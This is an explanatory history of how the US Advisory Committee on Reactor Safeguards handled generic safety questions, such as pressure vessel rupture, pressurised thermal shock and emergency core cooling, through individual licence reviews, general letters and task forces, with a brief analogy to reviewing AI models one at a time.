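# Generic Reactor Safety Issues and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, with Lessons for Risks Shared by AI Models

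## How American reactors were licensed and why some safety questions fit no single licence

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is a panel of outside experts that advises the American nuclear regulator on whether reactors are safe enough to build and run. It gives its advice in letters and cannot license reactors. In the 1960s it mostly reviewed reactors one at a time, as Congress had instructed, but it kept encountering questions that had little to do with the particular reactor under review. Doubts about how radiation affects thick steel, or whether emergency pumps would get water to the fuel in time, applied to dozens of plants. Engineers and lawyers came to call a safety question a generic issue, or generic item, if it was common to one type of reactor or to all reactors of a class.

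### The regulator and the two-step licence

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated American reactors, but regulation was not its main business. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress told the agency to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards, in addition to its older job of making nuclear weapons. According to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), the AEC employed about 7,000 people in the 1960s, while its regulatory staff, the engineers and lawyers who reviewed applications and wrote requirements, numbered 339 in 1964 and 540 in 1971. The chairman, Glenn Seaborg, estimated in 1967 that the commissioners spent about a sixth of their time on regulation. Critics objected to the conflict of interest almost from the start, and from 1955 onwards AEC officials kept replying that a separate agency might make sense in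 another five or ten years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975.

A utility needed two approvals, a construction permit and then an operating licence. It applied for the permit with a preliminary report on the plant's hazards. The design did not have to be complete, but the staff looked for "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the reactor without endangering the public. During construction, the company submitted a final report showing the finished design, which the staff and the committee also reviewed before the AEC granted an operating licence. Congress chose this process so that construction could begin before anyone had answered all the technical questions, which suited a young technology. It also meant that a hard question could legally remain unanswered for years, until the plant was already built.

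The AEC had to hold a public hearing before it issued a construction permit. From 1962 a three-member licensing board conducted the hearing, usually a hearing examiner trained in administrative law and two technical experts. The staff and the applicant settled their differences beforehand and both supported the application at the hearing, so any opposition came from outsiders who intervened. People disagreed about how thoroughly boards should review the technical issues. In 1965 an AEC-appointed panel, made up mostly of people from the industry, argued that a third technical review, after the staff's and the committee's, did not really improve safety. The AEC then told boards not to attempt one in uncontested cases and discouraged it in contested ones. The commissioners could review a board's decision, and anyone still dissatisfied could go to the federal courts.

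### The committee

The AEC formed the committee in 1953 by merging two advisory groups, one on reactor hazards and one on reactor sites. The committee was later established in law because of a dispute over a single reactor, which *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes in detail. In January 1956 a consortium of utilities that included Detroit Edison applied to build a sodium-cooled breeder reactor, later known as Fermi 1, on Lake Erie. The committee told the AEC in an internal report that it had too little information to say the reactor could run there without hazard to the public. The AEC voted three to one to issue the permit anyway, but added the word "conditional". The AEC refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan. It offered the report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress,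 but only on terms of confidentiality that the Joint Committee would not accept.

In 1957 Congress made the committee a statutory body of up to fifteen members serving four-year terms. It required the committee to review every application for a commercial power reactor, and required that its reports be public unless they held classified material. It also asked the committee to advise on the hazards of existing reactors and on proposed safety standards. The committee was therefore always legally free to write about reactors in general, but the work it had to do came as individual applications, each from a utility waiting for a decision.

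Committee members could not be employees of the nuclear industry, and most had full-time jobs in universities or national laboratories. They met once a month for about three days. A subcommittee took each application first, questioned the applicant and the staff, and reported to the full committee, which then wrote a letter to the chairman of the AEC. The foreword to the NRC's *A Compilation of Reports of The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 1957-1984* (1985), by the committee's chairman, describes these letters as the collegial opinion of the whole membership. A member who strongly disagreed could add comments. A typical letter approved the plant and listed some matters for the applicant to resolve before it asked for an operating licence. Many generic issues first appeared in writing in these lists.

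People saw early on that reviewing individual cases might be a poor use of the committee. Bowen and colleagues describe a 1961 study in which AEC staff proposed limiting the committee to significant or novel reactors and turning it towards broad principles of safety. Congress made a smaller change in 1962. It ended the automatic review of amendments to permits and licences but kept the committee's duty to review every new application, and that duty still stands.

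### Inside a light-water reactor

Nearly all American nuclear plants use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons that split uranium atoms, which makes the splitting (fission) more efficient. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets inside thin metal tubes, and bundles of these tubes make up the core. The core sits in the pressure vessel, a steel container with walls three to ten inches thick in the plants of the early 1960s and up to fourteen inches in the larger ones that followed. General Electric sold boiling-water reactors, in which the water boils inside the vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. The other three manufacturers, Westinghouse, Babcock and Wilcox, and Combustion Engineering, sold pressurised-water reactors, in which high pressure keeps the water liquid while it heats a second loop of water to make steam.

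Operators or automatic systems stop the reactor by pushing control rods into the core, where the rods absorb neutrons and end the fission. The core still produces heat because the radioactive products of earlier fission continue to decay. At the moment of shutdown, this decay gives off up to 7 percent of the heat the core was making before. Oyster Creek, a New Jersey plant that a utility ordered in 1963, had a core rated at 1,600 megawatts of heat, so decay there would have produced up to about 110 megawatts.

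The leftover heat is harmless while water keeps flowing. If a pipe breaks and the water drains out of the core, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident, the heat is enough to damage the fuel and perhaps melt it. The emergency core cooling system uses pumps, tanks and sprays to put water back. The containment, a steel or concrete shell around the reactor that is as high as twenty storeys in some plants, should keep radioactive material in if the fuel fails.

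For years reactor experts treated the containment as a last barrier that would hold in almost any accident, but by the mid-1960s they were less sure. A reactor vessel that burst could both drain the coolant from the core and throw pieces of steel through the containment wall. And as Walker explains, manufacturers had increased the power of their reactors without enlarging the containments in proportion, which left less room to absorb heat and pressure if the core melted. Only four companies sold light-water reactors, and Westinghouse and General Electric held 77 percent of the orders by 1968, so a doubt about one plant usually applied to many others.

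### Why a question could outgrow a licence case

The AEC could tolerate unresolved safety questions while few reactors were on order, but utilities ordered seven in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967. The size of reactors grew even faster than their number. Operating experience extended only to around 200 megawatts of electricity, yet manufacturers offered plants of 500, 800 and then more than 1,000 megawatts, largely by scaling up their designs on paper. Between the order for Oyster Creek (515 megawatts) in 1963 and its first commercial operation in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for thirty-eight larger plants. From 1965 to 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about half while its licensing and inspection caseload rose by about 600 percent.

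Reviewing one plant sometimes settled a problem common to many. In its 1964 report on the Connecticut Yankee plant, the committee asked for a study of what would happen if a control rod shot out of the core. According to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), this led to design changes across large light-water reactors, either to limit how much any one rod could affect the reaction or to add a mechanical restraint. This worked because engineers already knew enough to find a remedy, and manufacturers could build it into the next design.

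This process worked much less well when nobody knew the answer to a safety question. Finding out whether an emergency cooling system would save a large core required large experiments. The AEC planned a small reactor called LOFT (for Loss-of-Fluid Tests) in which researchers would deliberately cut off the cooling and let the core melt. In 1963 the agency hoped to have it ready by 1965. By July 1965 the melting test had slipped to April 1969, and an outside group of scientists told the commissioners that this was too late to help with decisions on reactor sites before the early 1970s. Meanwhile, the AEC continued to decide licence applications.

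No single applicant was likely to fill the gap. The AEC expected to spend about $35 million on safety research in fiscal 1966, more than half of the $66 million that General Electric charged for Oyster Creek. Even that budget did not cover all the tests that the AEC's advisers wanted. A utility that paid for such research would have had to delay its own plant for years while it waited for the results, which would also have benefited every other owner of the same type of reactor. Manufacturers had a stronger motive because they sold the same design many times, but they were also trying to persuade utilities that the technology was ready.

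A favourable finding on one plant did not settle the same questions for the next. Around 1960 the AEC had tried to write general rules on how far reactors should be from cities. Industry groups protested that the staff's sample calculation would make the rules too rigid, so the agency settled for looser guides and judged each case afresh. This was reasonable because designs changed from year to year, and a fixed rule might have missed a new hazard or blocked a better design. But it also meant that any question could be reopened. In 1966 Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, applied to build Dresden 3, a copy of Dresden 2, which the committee had found acceptable only the year before. Theos Thompson, a committee member from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected an easy review at last. Instead, it became one of the two cases in which the committee first pressed hard on the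 melting of a large core.

Sometimes the committee gave the same open question to one applicant after another. In January 1969 one of its consultants raised the possibility that control rods might fail to insert when an ordinary disturbance required it. The committee discussed this in its report on the Hatch 1 reactor and again in its report on the two Brunswick reactors, as Nuclear News describes. It recommended that each of the two utilities study the problem, though the possible fault was not peculiar to either site. Because every plant had its own licensing hearing, opponents could raise the same doubt at each one.

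The AEC kept approving plants in the meantime. A permit for one plant did not legally oblige it to grant another, but the next applicant could point to the permit and ask what had changed. Members of the committee saw this danger in 1965, when they were reviewing Dresden 2 and had begun to worry about large pressure vessels. They thought the plant acceptable at its rural site, about forty miles from Chicago, but Walker reports that they did not want anyone to cite their approval in favour of a similar reactor close to a city. They debated whether to deal with vessels within the Dresden case or separately, then approved the plant and sent the AEC a general letter about vessels at the same time.

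Each permit issued while a safety question was open also added a plant that might later need a backfit, a new safety requirement on a plant already licensed or built. Separate letters let the committee raise a general concern without delaying a particular plant, but the letters alone did not keep track of which questions remained unanswered. The committee began tracking open questions in a list of generic items, which ACRS's *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1976) dates to December 1972.

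Artificial intelligence raises a similar organisational problem. Per-model review is the testing and approval of one AI model at a time, by its developer or an outside body, before or after release. It is a sensible way to catch faults peculiar to that model. But where developers use similar data and training methods, one cause may produce the same fault in several companies' models, and the research needed to understand it may take longer than a developer can delay any one release. The reviewer of the next model is then in roughly the position the committee was in at Dresden. The parallel has limits, since a nuclear plant took about seven years to plan and build in 1967, and its owner could not replace the pressure vessel as easily as a developer can update a model. These differences affect which remedies would carry over, but they do not make it easier to settle a fault common to many models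 while reviewing only one.

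## Pressure vessel rupture: the 1965 letter and what followed

The containments of light-water reactors could hold the steam from a broken pipe, but engineers did not design them for a pressure vessel that suddenly split open. The industry considered that accident "incredible", meaning too unlikely to design for. Every large light-water reactor depended on the premise that the vessel would not burst, which the committee began to doubt in 1965 while reviewing Dresden 2.

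### Dresden 2 and the two letters

The industry had reasons for its confidence. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had written codes for boilers and pressure vessels since 1915, and in 1963 it published one for nuclear vessels. Large vessels that met these codes had an excellent record. But C. Rogers McCullough, a former chairman of the committee, doubted that this record was good evidence about reactor vessels. He told a symposium in April 1965, Walker recounts, that ordinary vessels had done well for fifty years partly because inspectors examined them regularly and owners repaired the flaws. Nobody had been doing this for reactor vessels. Research on how radiation changes metals had also just begun, and some American and British tests suggested that under certain conditions a vessel might break rapidly at operating temperature.

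At about the same time, a subcommittee heard mostly encouraging evidence from the industry, but its members still worried about how manufacturers made large vessels and about the thicker walls those vessels needed. They feared that the bolts holding down the vessel's head might come loose and fly through the containment, perhaps with the head, but they thought a large crack in the wall was more plausible.

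Commonwealth Edison's application for Dresden 2 forced the committee to decide what to do about these worries. At 715 megawatts, the reactor would be considerably larger than any the AEC had licensed. David Okrent, a committee member and nuclear physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, asked the utility and General Electric what would happen if the vessel ruptured. A General Electric representative said the containment could withstand a partial break in the vessel but not a complete one.

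Members disagreed about whether a massive rupture could happen, and what it would mean for the permit if it could. Nunzio Palladino of Pennsylvania State University argued that if such failures were credible, the committee needed much more information about large vessels even for remote sites. Okrent and others mainly wanted to warn manufacturers and utilities to answer the question before they proposed plants closer to cities. The committee satisfied everyone by approving the plant in one letter and writing about vessels in another, and sent both on 24 November 1965.

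In its approval letter, *Report on Dresden Nuclear Power Station* (1965), the committee treated the vessel as an ordinary engineering matter and did not mention that it might burst. Members asked the vessel's designers to watch for problems that its large size might cause, such as vibration. They wanted General Electric or independent experts to check the designers' stress calculations, and they urged the applicant to leave inspectors enough room to look for flaws once the plant was running.

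The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards addressed that possibility in the general letter, *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965). The committee asked the industry and the AEC to make a rupture less likely through better stress analysis, better inspection during manufacture and service, and better ways to judge how the steel and any flaws in it would change over the vessel's life. It also asked them to find ways to limit the harm if a vessel burst anyway. It suggested a containment that could withstand the pressure and the flying pieces, and a way of cooling or flooding the core that would work even if the vessel moved and broke. If designers could not guarantee the containment, they should find another way to prevent a large uncontrolled release of radioactivity.

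The committee agreed with the industry that a rupture was very unlikely and said that reactors posed no undue hazard to the public. It argued for acting anyway because reactors were becoming more numerous, larger, more powerful and closer to cities. Suppose, for illustration, that each vessel has a one in 100,000 chance of bursting in a given year. Few people would refuse a permit to one plant over that risk, but with a hundred such plants, the chance that at least one bursts is about one in a thousand each year. A board deciding a single application has no obvious way to account for this combined risk.

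### How the AEC and the industry responded

The AEC had received no warning of the letter. When it released the text, it attached its own statement, which it had never done before. The agency said that it was already expanding its safety research and that its steering committee on reactor safety research would give the recommendations prompt attention. Meanwhile, it would continue to establish the safety of reactors through detailed case-by-case analysis. This was not very reassuring, because the steering committee had met fourteen times between August and November 1965 without settling which research should come first, and the AEC had come to accept the premise about vessels in one plant after another through the same case-by-case analysis.

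Industry spokesmen were openly hostile. Several complained that the committee was raising theoretical problems, and one told a reporter, "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine." Another asked where this would stop and whether the committee knew something the industry did not. A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, said he believed the possibility of massive failure had been "reduced to zero".

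The committee could not refuse a licence, and it was not trying to hold up construction. It had approved Dresden 2 on the same day as the letter, and in early 1966 it accepted two more plants in fairly isolated places without asking for new design features. The industry's complaint about proof still deserves to be taken seriously, because an adviser who can raise any hypothetical accident without consequence to himself could in principle stop anything from being built. But the committee could hardly supply the proof the industry wanted. Large irradiated vessels did not yet exist, so nobody could show by experience either that one might burst or that the chance was zero.

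A few weeks later the commissioners and senior staff discussed the letter with the committee. The commissioners worried about pending applications and about whether nuclear plants could still compete with coal. Committee members said they did not want a moratorium on licences. They thought better inspection would not be prohibitively expensive, but they could not estimate the cost of new designs until someone had done the research. They cared most about design changes for reactors near cities. The regulatory staff replied that it could not draw that distinction and would have to require the same protection at every plant. This made the design changes, the more ambitious half of the committee's advice, much more expensive to adopt.

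### Better vessels

The advisory committee made quick progress on vessel quality. It informally urged manufacturers to tighten their procedures, but they did not think they had a problem and gave it little encouragement. It then approached the ASME's committee on nuclear vessels, which agreed to re-examine the 1963 code. Because that might take years, the advisory committee also asked the regulatory staff to set stricter standards in the meantime.

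The staff normally issued broad guidance and deferred to outside code-writing bodies on the details. This time it worked with the committee, the AEC's reactor development division and Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write detailed criteria for the design, manufacture, inspection and testing of vessels, and it published them for comment in August 1967. The criteria required the reactor's owner to employ a qualified representative to make sure the manufacturer did the work properly. The staff decided not to publish specific criteria for inspection during operation, but it told the industry that it would check every application to see whether inspectors could reach the vessel.

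Experts from the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, complained that existing technology could not meet some of the criteria and that the AEC should have taken its concerns to the people who wrote the code. The AEC described the criteria as guidelines, but it used them to judge applications and made applicants explain how they would follow them. The ASME eventually adopted a number of the criteria. A concern that began with one boiling-water reactor in Illinois thus became part of the specifications for reactor vessels across the industry, and utilities applying for permits did not have to argue the issue from scratch.

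This was easier because an engineering society already had a code to amend, manufacturers could apply most of the changes to the next vessel they made, and nobody had to concede that a vessel might burst. By July 1974 the committee was discussing real inspections. For its *Report on Pilgrim Nuclear Power Station Unit 1* (1974), it reviewed the results of a mechanised ultrasonic examination of a vessel in service.

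### Zion and protection against a burst vessel

The committee had much less success in getting designers to plan for a rupture. The test case was Commonwealth Edison's 1968 proposal for two pressurised-water reactors at Zion, Illinois, a town of 14,000 people on Lake Michigan. Waukegan, with 65,000 people, was less than four miles away. The reactors were the largest the committee had reviewed for a fairly populous area.

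At its June meeting the committee postponed its report on Zion. *Summary of 98th ACRS Meeting* (McKinley, 1968) attributes the delay to a separate dispute about instruments and to Okrent's concern about how the plant would handle a vessel failure. Members agreed to attempt a second general letter, on protection against certain kinds of vessel failure at sites at least as populous as Zion, and three of them were to draft it independently. Walker quotes from a July 1968 draft that probably came out of this effort. In it the committee praised progress in making and inspecting vessels but called for "substantial additional measures" at sites with substantially more people nearby. The committee never sent the letter, for reasons Walker could not establish.

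The committee approved the Zion permit that month, in a report reprinted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Compilation of Reports of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1985). The utility had made some concessions. As at Indian Point 2 in New York, the concrete cavity around each vessel would limit the vessel's movement if it split lengthwise. The original design would flood the cavity only to about two feet above the bottom of the core. The utility had shown that it could flood the cavity above the top of the core, but it promised to install that system only if research showed that sudden cooling could break the vessel.

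Okrent did not oppose the permit but added three pages of his own. He thought that better manufacture and inspection would be enough for remote plants if research on irradiated steel turned out well. For a site like Zion, he wanted designers to plan from the start for a leak or split in the vessel wall. Because a rupture was so unlikely, he was willing to let them use realistic assumptions instead of the very cautious ones normally required for safety systems. But he conceded that the engineering for Zion was too far along to change without major delay and expense, so he asked the utility only to study what it could still do within the existing design. The committee replied in its report that it had considered his points and found the position at Zion satisfactory.

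One weakness of approving a plant while writing a general letter was that the letter gave no one a deadline. Commonwealth Edison was the applicant in both cases, and in the two and a half years between them neither the AEC nor the industry had turned the committee's suggestions into a design requirement. By the time the committee reviewed a plant at the kind of site it had warned about, the design was too advanced to change cheaply. When the committee reviewed Zion's operating licence in August 1972, it agreed that the utility could postpone deciding on full flooding of the cavity, since any danger from sudden cooling would appear only after many years of irradiation.

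Outsiders also kept asking about rupture. In September 1971, Whitelaw, a professor of mechanical and nuclear engineering, began a list of questions about a Michigan plant by asking for the probability of an explosive rupture that would throw out pieces at high speed (*Questions Concerning Midland Nuclear Powerplant, Units #1 and #2*, Whitelaw 1971).

### The committee's 1974 estimate

The committee published its own answer in January 1974, in a study of reactor vessel integrity, WASH-1285. Bender (1982), a committee member, summarises its main finding in a draft for his colleagues, *Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) in Nuclear Power Plant Reactor Vessels*. For vessels that met the ASME code and received the inspections it required, the committee put the probability of a "disruptive failure" below one in a million per reactor-year. It thought a failure too severe for the plant's safety systems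 was even less likely.

If that is right, a hundred reactors running for forty years each would together have less than one chance in 250 of even one such failure, which would largely justify the industry's original premise. But operating experience alone could not confirm the number, because supporting a rate below one in a million with 95 percent confidence would take about three million reactor-years without a failure. The committee had instead reasoned from engineering and manufacturing practice. It assumed that engineers understood the steel and the effects of radiation well enough to make cautious predictions, that inspectors would find significant flaws before they grew dangerous, and that operators could keep the vessel warm enough to stay tough whenever the stress on it was high. The estimate depends on those assumptions, and events later in the decade raised doubts about the last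 two.

### How radiation and cold water can break a vessel

Vessel steel is tough at high temperatures, where it stretches and absorbs energy before it tears, and brittle at low temperatures, where a crack can run through it with little warning. Engineers call these two ranges the upper shelf and the lower shelf. They mark the position of the transition between them with a reference temperature, which they find by striking or pulling small samples of the steel.

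Neutrons from the core displace atoms in the steel, which moves the transition to a higher temperature. Copper makes the effect worse, and some welds in the early vessels contained up to 0.35 percent copper because manufacturers had used copper-coated welding rods. Bender estimated that even on conservative assumptions, the reference temperature of the worst vessels rose by less than 15°F a year. Engineers assumed that the rise was proportional to the neutron dose, so at that rate a weld with a reference temperature of 40°F when new could reach at most 190°F after ten years. In normal operation the wall is much hotter than this and remains tough, but it could fracture if something cools it.

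If cold water reaches the inner surface, the steel there tries to shrink while the hotter steel behind it does not, which puts the inner surface under tension. The inner surface is also where neutrons have done the most damage. To predict whether a crack there will grow, engineers calculate the stress intensity at its tip. In the simplest case, a crack in a large plate, the formula is

K = σ√(πa)

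where σ is the stress on the plate and a is half the length of the crack, or roughly its depth if it starts at a surface. The crack begins to grow when K exceeds the toughness of the steel. It stops if it reaches steel tough enough to arrest it, which may well happen, because the wall is warmer and less damaged further in.

Solving the formula for crack size gives the largest crack the steel can tolerate, a = (toughness/σ)²/π. At a stress of 50,000 pounds per square inch and a toughness of 200, in the usual American units (thousands of pounds per square inch, times the square root of an inch), that crack is about 5 inches. If radiation and cold together reduce the toughness to 50, it is about a third of an inch. The stress and the lower toughness are only illustrations, but because the formula squares the toughness, steel that loses three-quarters of its toughness can tolerate a crack only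 one-sixteenth as large at any given stress.

Engineers had once considered it good enough to find flaws about an inch deep. Ultrasonic inspection worked best at depths beyond about a quarter of the wall's thickness, but the cracks that mattered for thermal shock started near the inner surface, under a rough layer of stainless steel about three-sixteenths of an inch thick. The committee asked for better inspection in 1965 and again in 1974. In 1982 Bender found that the ability to detect flaws had improved little despite a great deal of research.

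The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards knew about thermal shock in 1968, but its main concern was still a large pipe break, after which the emergency system would pour cold water into a hot vessel. According to McKinley's summary of the June meeting, the four manufacturers approached the question differently. Babcock and Wilcox used a very simple and very conservative model, Combustion Engineering used a more complicated and less conservative one, and Westinghouse had spent at least $100,000 on the most sophisticated. General Electric saw no problem, because its vessels had thinner walls and received less neutron damage. All four lacked accurate values for the toughness of thick irradiated steel, which an AEC research programme on heavy steel sections expected to supply in four or five years. In July, the committee suggested a new analysis of the neutron dose that the vessel wall would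 receive at Rancho Seco, a planned California plant.

The research took longer than expected. Knuth, the NRC's director of reactor safety research, reported one encouraging test in which a vessel with a flaw through its wall did not burst, even under the scaled equivalent of the highest pressure predicted for an accident. But the steel in that test was on the upper shelf, the temperature range in which it is toughest. The ACRS still counted thermal shock as unresolved in its 1977 list of generic items. Calculations suggested that a crack would stop partway through the wall, but nobody had done the experiments needed to check them.

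### Rancho Seco and the search for a rule

In 1978 an accident at Rancho Seco showed that a vessel could be shocked in other ways. After the reactor had shut down, a fault in the feedwater system and a loss of instruments led an operator to let cold water flow at full rate into a steam generator. This rapidly cooled the reactor's water and therefore the vessel wall. Meanwhile pumps injected more water at high pressure, so the wall was stressed by pressure and cooling at once, which engineers call pressurised thermal shock. Because the pressure stayed high, instead of falling as it does when water escapes through a large pipe break, it was less certain that a crack would stop growing.

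Bender explained that the vessel survived because it was too new for neutrons to have made it brittle, and that a rupture would also have required a large enough crack in the wrong place and direction. Many experts concluded that this combination was too unlikely to be a serious concern if operators were careful. But it was luck that the vessel was new, and it would become more brittle with age. Bender thought some plants might reach their limits within a few years.

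In March 1982 Palladino, who had argued about Dresden 2 as a committee member and was now chairman of the NRC, asked the committee to criticise the staff's plans for the problem. By then the owners of each manufacturer's reactors had sent in analyses and said there was no immediate danger, but their arguments differed. The Babcock and Wilcox owners hoped to show that the injected water would not chill the wall so severely. The Combustion Engineering owners relied on warm prestressing, in which a crack stops growing once the stress at its tip begins to fall. The Westinghouse owners were estimating probabilities. Pacific Northwest Laboratory reviewed the evidence on eight reactors for the NRC and concluded that none would suffer a vessel failure from this cause for at least several more years of operation. It added that operators would often have to step in to end the event.

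It is hard for operators to step in because, if a small pipe breaks, the core needs the same cold water that endangers the vessel. An operator who turns off the pumps to save the vessel may damage the fuel. Bender therefore preferred measures that avoided this choice, such as better controls on feedwater and a way to reduce the pressure quickly. Owners could also slow the damage by rearranging the fuel so that fewer neutrons reached the vessel wall. In the cores that leaked the most neutrons, this could cut the dose rate by a factor of four, which would reduce a rise of 15°F a year to about 4°F. Heating the vessel above 700°F might restore some of the lost toughness, but Bender wanted a demonstration before anyone tried it on a working plant.

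The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fracture Toughness Requirements for Light-Water Nuclear Power Reactors* (1983) amended the agency's rules on the toughness of vessel steel and on the programmes by which owners monitor changes in it. A later rule on thermal shock, 10 CFR 50.61, set screening temperatures for vessels, which gave owners and the agency's staff a common measure in place of the manufacturers' separate arguments. These rules, like every measure in Bender's draft, were meant to keep the vessel from breaking. None of them provided for a vessel that broke anyway, although Okrent had wanted designers to do so at Zion.

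## Emergency core cooling: from a withheld letter to a national rule

Designers counted on emergency cooling and the containment as two separate protections against a broken pipe. In the summer of 1966, about seven months after its letter on pressure vessels, the committee saw that the two might not be independent, because in a large reactor a core that melted for lack of cooling could also break the containment.

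### Dresden 3, Indian Point 2 and the withheld letter

Decay heat would keep a melted core hot, and nobody knew exactly what the molten core of a large plant would do. It might melt through the vessel and then the concrete floor and sink into the ground, a scenario engineers nicknamed the China syndrome. It might also cause a steam or chemical explosion that broke the containment sooner.

In June 1966 the committee asked Commonwealth Edison and General Electric what would happen if the core of Dresden 3 melted. According to Walker, neither had a satisfactory answer. The committee postponed its decisions on Dresden 3 and on Indian Point 2 in New York, which at 916 megawatts would be three times as large as the reactor already on its site. General Electric could not suggest a way to cope with a melted core, so it offered better emergency cooling. Westinghouse, which would supply Indian Point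 2, proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel to solidify molten fuel. It considered the device unproven, however, and also relied mainly on preventing a melt.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved both plants. Its public report on Dresden 3, dated 16 August, listed the new equipment: a high-pressure injection system, a high-volume flooding system, two core sprays and a connection to river water. The committee thought these would very probably prevent a meltdown after a pipe break. But it noted that such systems were at an early stage of development and that their failures might be related, so it also asked for better design and inspection of the pipes. The report did not mention that a melted core might get through the containment.

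Okrent, now the committee's chairman, had drafted a separate letter about that danger with Palladino and Harry Monson, a nuclear engineer at Argonne. They asked the AEC to make emergency cooling more reliable and to look for ways for a reactor to survive a core melt even if emergency cooling failed. They wanted both efforts to reach "a high state of development" within two years. They considered existing designs good enough for remote sites but wanted more protection for reactors closer to cities.

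The AEC had complained that the 1965 vessel letter came without warning, so this time the committee showed its draft to Harold Price, the director of regulation, who passed it to the commissioners. On 8 September they asked the committee to withhold the letter. They considered a core melt with failed emergency cooling highly unlikely, and the agency was already paying for research on it. They also feared that the public would misunderstand the letter when some people were already opposing Indian Point 2. Seaborg also worried about the letter's effect on the industry. He proposed a task force on core melting and emergency cooling and asked the committee to wait for its report.

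Some members protested that they had agreed to approve the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go out. But the committee gave way, partly because it liked the idea of a task force and partly because it did not want the industry to think it capricious. A licensing board held its hearing on Indian Point 2 on 14 and 15 September, and the AEC issued the permit a month later. People who came to the hearing to speak about possible accidents did not know the draft letter existed, so they could not cite it. In October the committee sent Seaborg a much milder document, a list of research priorities with core melting and emergency cooling at the top.

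### The Ergen task force

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a former member of the committee, led the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. In December 1966 Ergen told the committee that this membership raised the "possibility that its final report would be too optimistic". The AEC had asked for a report in about two months, but the task force took a year. Ergen and a minority of his colleagues thought many of the task force's conclusions were judgments, not established facts. They considered publishing a dissent but dropped the idea when the others agreed to revisions.

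In its October 1967 report, the task force acknowledged that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that existing containments would hold. The molten fuel might escape within a few hours or days. This was the first official public admission that a loss-of-coolant accident could breach the containment, and it largely confirmed the premise of the withheld letter.

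The task force still thought the industry could rely on existing types of emergency cooling, and it recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive a melted core. Walker notes that it also gave too little weight to a chemical problem. The metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, are mostly zirconium, which melts at about 3,600°F but reacts with steam at much lower temperatures. The reaction gives off heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle, so the tubes may shatter and the core may lose its shape before anything melts.

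The regulatory staff thought the task force had expressed more confidence than the available tests justified. The committee complained to Seaborg in February 1968 that it had learned little about new designs, which its members had cared about most. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no hint of its contents and withdrew the report number, which made copies harder to obtain.

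From 1967, the safety of a large plant depended much more on emergency cooling, because the containment might fail without it. No one had yet tested an emergency cooling system on a nuclear core during a loss of coolant.

### Research that fell behind

In 1967 the AEC changed the purpose of its LOFT reactor from melting a core to testing emergency cooling. The change made sense, but engineers had to redesign the equipment, and construction nearly stopped for two years.

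Other factors also delayed the tests. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the work poorly, and the AEC eventually transferred the main responsibility to Idaho Nuclear. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, insisted on strict quality standards for the test reactor. Phillips objected that these would take time without teaching much about a reactor built to undergo an accident. Shaw replied that a faulty part could ruin the results. In 1967 Phillips had expected to start tests with a nuclear core in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main ones before late 1974.

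The programme also had to compete for money with the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Both the commissioners and the Joint Committee considered the breeder the future of the industry. When the government tightened budgets in the late 1960s, Shaw cut safety research on light-water reactors and increased it for breeders. At the time, utilities were building dozens of light-water reactors, while the first large breeder was still being planned. Annual spending on light-water safety fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The breeder's share was only $7 million in fiscal 1970, so it explains only part of the shortfall.

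Manufacturers did not want to fill the gap. They thought their designs were already safe enough, and an ACRS staff member left one meeting with the impression that they expected whoever raised the questions to pay for the answers. The Bureau of the Budget asked why the AEC needed to spend more on safety research if it was licensing reactors that it had judged to be safe. The agency answered that a construction permit was not an operating licence, and that it had many safety questions to settle before a substantial number of these plants could run. This described the licensing process accurately, but it also meant that the AEC was relying on research that was repeatedly delayed while construction continued.

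### The tests of 1970 and 1971

Before using a real reactor, the researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a core. They ran four of these "semiscale" tests in November and December 1970. They opened a break in the heated model so that the water rushed out, which engineers call blowdown, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. Idaho Nuclear reported in February 1971 that the emergency water had provided little or no cooling.

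The model differed from a power plant in ways that could have caused this result. Its core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real plant. It had a single loop of piping, so water pushed out of that loop had no other way to reach the core. A commercial pressurised-water reactor has two to four loops, and water could still arrive through the unbroken ones. The tests therefore did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a plant, but they did show that the methods used to predict its performance, which plants also relied on, left out something important. One of the scientists said his team felt fairly sure that it could flood a real core but could not put a number on the margin of safety.

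At about the same time, Oak Ridge reported that overheated cladding tubes might swell by more than 100 percent, which could block the channels between them. Industry experiments had suggested a maximum of 60 percent. The laboratory also found serious embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F and after thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F, although manufacturers claimed that cladding would not fail below 2,700°F. A temperature limit alone therefore could not guarantee sound cladding, because the time spent at high temperature also mattered.

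Price told the committee in March 1971 that the staff was no longer sure it could testify "with reasonable assurance" about emergency cooling at several plants under review. Five applications were ready for decision and dozens more were waiting. Price appointed a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of the committee who was now his technical adviser. Hanauer soon learned that workers had taken the semiscale model apart to build a better one, that there was no money to put it back together, and that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT at Idaho were about to lose their jobs.

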